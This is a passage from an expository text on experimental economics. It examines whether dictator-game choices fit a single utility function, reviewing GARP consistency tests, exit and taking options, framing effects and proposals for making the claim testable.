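He also proposed an index of how bad a violation is. When giving was expensive, (35, 15) would have cost Ann only 35/3 + 15 = 26.7 of her 40 tokens, so she passed up a choice that would have taken two thirds of her budget. The same is true of (15, 35) when giving was cheap, so her index is 0.67. Someone with no violations has an index of 1, and Andreoni and Miller treat 0.95 or above as close enough.

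### Who passes

Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and only 3 had an index below 0.95. To check that the test could detect inconsistent choices, Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random. With 8 decisions, 78% of the simulated people violated GARP, and with 11, 95% did. So most of the students chose as if each had one function of the two payoffs.

They didn't all have the same function, though. Three simple ones exactly fit 76 of the students. The middle columns give the number of tokens each type would pass out of 60:

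| What the student maximises | Passed token worth 2, kept token 1 | Passed token worth 1, kept token 2 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| The sum of the two payoffs | 60 | 0 | 11 |

If the system's function is the total amount of money, it ranks the options the same way as a student's own function only for the 11 students in the last row. The 25 who always equalised payoffs also valued the stranger's money like their own, but they would often disagree with those 11 about how to divide it. The remaining 100 students came close to one of the three patterns without matching it.

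Random choices can look consistent over only eight decisions. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 Berkeley students make 50 decisions each by clicking on a graph. Only 8 students had no violations, and all 8 kept everything every time. But 54 students had a consistency index above 0.90, compared with only 12 of 25,000 simulated random choosers. The random choosers averaged 0.60 over 50 decisions and 0.91 over 8, so a high index is much stronger evidence of consistency after 50 decisions than after 8.

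The other 22 students, more than a quarter, made choices that don't come very close to fitting any function of the two payoffs. This may have little to do with altruism. In an experiment by Reinhard Sippel that Andreoni and Miller cite, people chose among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, and 95% of them violated GARP.

With 50 decisions per person, Fisman and colleagues could estimate a separate function for each student. They used the form

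*U* = [*αs*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*o*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*),

where *s* is the student's own payoff, *o* is the other person's, and *α* is the weight on her own. The number *ρ* describes how she responds to the price of giving. At *ρ* = 1 the function is a weighted sum, and as *ρ* falls without limit it approaches the smaller of the two payoffs. Someone with a positive *ρ* spends more of her budget on the stranger when giving is cheap, which raises the total. Someone with a negative *ρ* spends more when giving is expensive, which reduces the gap between them.

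Excluding the selfish students and those with an index below 0.80 left 45 estimates. By these estimates, 24 students leaned towards raising the total and 16 towards reducing the gap, while 5 spent about the same share whatever the price. A weighted sum of money payoffs would therefore describe most of them inaccurately, although each may have a valid utility function.

We also can't infer from how Ann weighs her own payoff against Bob's how she would weigh Bob's against Carol's, which is the kind of trade-off a planner has to make. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added budgets for three people in the published version of their paper to separate these two trade-offs.

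Some people's utility falls when another person gains. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students fixed numbers of tokens, such as 10 for the student and 130 for the other person, and let them choose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, the student gets $1 and the other person $13. At 5 cents, both get half as much. Eight of the 34 chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person. A well-behaved utility function that includes this dislike of falling behind still fits the choices of four of the eight.

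Passing the test doesn't show why a student gives. One who always splits the money equally might enjoy the stranger's gain, think equal shares are fair, want to look decent to the experimenter, or be acting from commitment in Sen's sense. The same utility function would fit her choices in each case. Because each student made all her decisions in one sitting, someone with separate rankings for her roles as consumer and citizen would also pass, as long as she stayed in one role throughout.

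### When the stranger already has money

In Andreoni and Miller's dictator games, the stranger always started with nothing. Suppose instead that the experimenter first moves $1 from the giver to the stranger. If the giver's utility depends only on final payoffs, and she would otherwise have given $5 out of $10, she should now give only $4, since that still leaves each of them with $5. Becker's parent followed the same logic when she cut her gift by exactly the amount the government had transferred to her child.

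Real dictators cut their gifts by much less. When Gary Bolton and Elena Katok moved $3 from the dictator to the recipient in a 1998 experiment, the average gift fell by only 86 cents, from $3.48 to $2.62.

Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011), in *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving*, repeated the GARP test with 119 dictators and 18 decisions. The recipient started with some money in 12 of the decisions. Only 40% of the dictators passed, compared with 90% of Andreoni and Miller's students. When Korenok and colleagues let utility depend on the amount given as well as on the two final payoffs, 66% passed. About 95% of simulated random choosers still failed this more lenient test, so the improvement isn't only due to the extra variable making the function easier to fit.

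As with Margolis's Smith, one utility function can still describe such a dictator, but only if it depends on what she herself gave as well as on what each person ends up with.

### Changing what else she could do

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options people prefer. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, studied nearly 200 dictators, varying what they could do and where the money came from. In two of the treatments, as described by Capraro and colleagues, dictators had $10 and recipients had $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, and $2.50 was a common gift. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, gifts no longer clustered at $2.50 and the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20% took the dollar.

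A function of payoffs can't easily explain this. If Ann prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing, she may switch to taking $1 when she can, but having that option shouldn't make her prefer giving nothing to giving $2.50. Only people who switch to taking should stop giving, so at least 70 − 20 = 50% should still give. Different people faced the two menus, so we can't identify anyone who reversed her preference, but Capraro and colleagues conclude that some people would. They add that Nicholas Bardsley and, later, Alexander Cappelen and co-authors found similar results.

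Other dictators avoid the decision. Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people skip a dictator game and still receive the most they could have earned by playing. Some people who would have shared if they had to play chose to leave. Suppose Ann would keep $8 and give $2. She prefers (8, 2) to (10, 0) when she has to play, yet she chooses to leave with (10, 0) when she can. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes found that some dictators would even pay $1 to leave a $10 game. Such a dictator gets $9 and the stranger gets nothing, though she could have stayed and kept all $10.

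Some exits are consistent with a utility function that depends only on payoffs. In an experiment from *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* (Capraro, 2018), people could either take a stranger's 30 cents or hand over their own. With no other option, 28% handed over their money. When they could also leave for free, 70% left and only 3% handed it over. But leaving let both people keep their 30 cents and was the only option with an equal split, so someone who likes equality could leave for that reason alone. The choices were also hypothetical, although 21% still gave their money away when Capraro repeated the no-exit version with real money.

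In another of these experiments, 17% of people chose to let a stranger have 20 cents rather than have 30 cents themselves. A utility function that adds up weighted payoffs can reproduce this choice if it gives the stranger's money more than 1.5 times the weight of their own. But their explanations suggest that many of them chose this way because they thought taking was wrong or giving was right, whatever the amounts, and not because they valued the stranger's money more.

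People may also avoid finding out how their choice will affect others. Suppose Ann must choose between $6 and $5 for herself. A coin toss has already decided whether Bob gets $1 if she takes the $6 and $5 if she takes the $5, or whether those two amounts for Bob are swapped. She can look at the result for free. If she gives Bob's money half the weight of her own, the $6 option is worth 6.5 or 8.5 to her, and the $5 option is worth 7.5 or 5.5. Without looking, she should take the $6, which is worth 7.5 on average. If she looks, she can choose the better option each time, for an average of 8.

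Someone who cares about Bob's payoff has a reason to look at free information about it, and someone who doesn't care has no reason to refuse it. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) cites a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which people controlled what they knew to avoid a definite judgment of themselves. A utility function that depends only on payoffs can't represent that motive.

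In 2025, Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu reported a newer experiment in which 104 dictators set the probability of each option in four menus. The options in one menu were to keep all of $10, split it equally or give it all away. Each of the other three menus left out one of these options. According to Hashidate and Yoshihara, only 17% of the dictators chose a single option for certain in every menu. Someone who maximises the expected value of a function of payoffs never gains by mixing options, though she loses nothing by mixing those that tie for best. Epstein and Segal's quadratic functions can favour a coin toss, but they fit only 41% of the dictators, because many spread their probability over more than two options.

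In the same experiment, 42% of the dictators violated regularity, the principle that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Even people whose tastes change at random should satisfy it, as long as the new option doesn't affect those tastes.

### Changing the words

Experimenters can also change only the description of the options, keeping the payoffs the same. In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal division with a larger total. Capraro and colleagues report that more people chose the larger total when it was called "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was called "more fair".

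This is better evidence against a function of payoffs than a more famous result, in which people cooperated at different rates in the prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenters called it the "community game" or the "Wall Street game". A player who cares only about payoffs may still choose differently under the two names, because she may expect more cooperation from someone playing a community game. In the trade-off game, nobody else makes a decision, so such expectations can't affect the choice.

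The ultimatum game gives similar evidence. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other declines, both get nothing. People declined more often when the experimenters described declining as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they described it as "reducing the proposer's payoff". The player who declines already knows the offer, so her expectations about the proposer can't explain the difference either.

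Lying also affects people's choices. Uri Gneezy had one player send another a message about which of two options would earn the receiver more. Many senders told the truth when a lie would have paid them better. When people chose between the same options without sending a message, they more often took the one that paid them better, so the senders weren't just being generous.

Some wording effects are less reliable. In some experiments, dictators were more generous when the recipient started with the money and the dictator had to take it, but Capraro and colleagues list four studies that didn't reproduce this. They find more agreement that morally loaded instructions affect giving. Being watched may also matter. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away 23% of the money when a token was worth the same to both people, while two studies with stricter, "double-blind" anonymity found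 averages of 9% and 15%.

### Making the claim testable

All of this is evidence against utility functions that depend only on payoffs. It doesn't refute the claim that each person has one utility function, because we can describe the options in more detail, as we could for the woman who backed a garden at the neighbours' meeting and a clinic in the referendum. We can then treat giving nothing when taking $1 was possible as a different outcome from giving nothing when it wasn't, so some function will fit whatever people choose.

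The claim is testable only if we specify in advance which features count and how they enter the function. We can then test it by estimating a function in one experiment and using it to predict behavior in another. Andreoni and Miller's estimates implied that between 6% and 22% of people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they had run years earlier. The actual rate was 20%, so the prediction succeeded, but a range that wide could easily have included the actual rate by chance.

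Korenok and colleagues made more precise predictions. Their function of payoffs and the amount given implied that moving $3 to the recipient would reduce the average gift by $1.17, fairly close to the 86 cents that Bolton and Katok found. They also applied it to a version of List's experiment in which dictators could take all of the recipient's $5, assuming that not taking a dollar is the same as giving one. They correctly predicted that recipients would do worse when dictators could take, but they expected recipients to end up with $3.58 on average, and the actual figure was $2.52.

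Nyborg's two roles, consumer and citizen, need a similar test. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer she would pay $20 for a cleaner lake when asked to answer as a consumer, and $80 when asked to answer as a citizen. The gap doesn't show that she has two utility functions, because he asked her two different questions. A better experiment would assign the roles at random, tell everyone what other people will pay, and estimate functions from half of the answers. If separate functions for the two roles predicted the other half better than one function fitted to both roles, there would be reason to keep two. If they didn't, we could use one, even if people's answers differed between the roles.

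Hashidate and Yoshihara propose a testable restriction on how menus affect choices. In their model, a basically selfish person feels pressure from whichever available option best meets her own norm, and the rest of the menu affects her only through its payoffs. Suppose her norm favours larger gifts. Adding the option to give away all $10 to a menu of "split equally" and "keep everything" raises the standard set by the best available option. In their worked example, this increases the probability of an equal split from 28.5% to 32.2%, which violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. But if giving everything away is already on the menu, adding either of the other options can't raise the probability of any existing one. The 42% who violated regularity fit the model only if their violations occurred where the standard rose.

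List's experiment seems to conflict with this restriction. Letting dictators take $1 doesn't add a more generous option, so under this norm the share who give nothing shouldn't rise. If people did switch from giving to giving nothing, as Capraro and colleagues infer, either the restriction is wrong or the chance to take changed what people regarded as generous. The second explanation requires specifying beforehand which new options will change people's norms. Otherwise, the function will again fit whatever people do.
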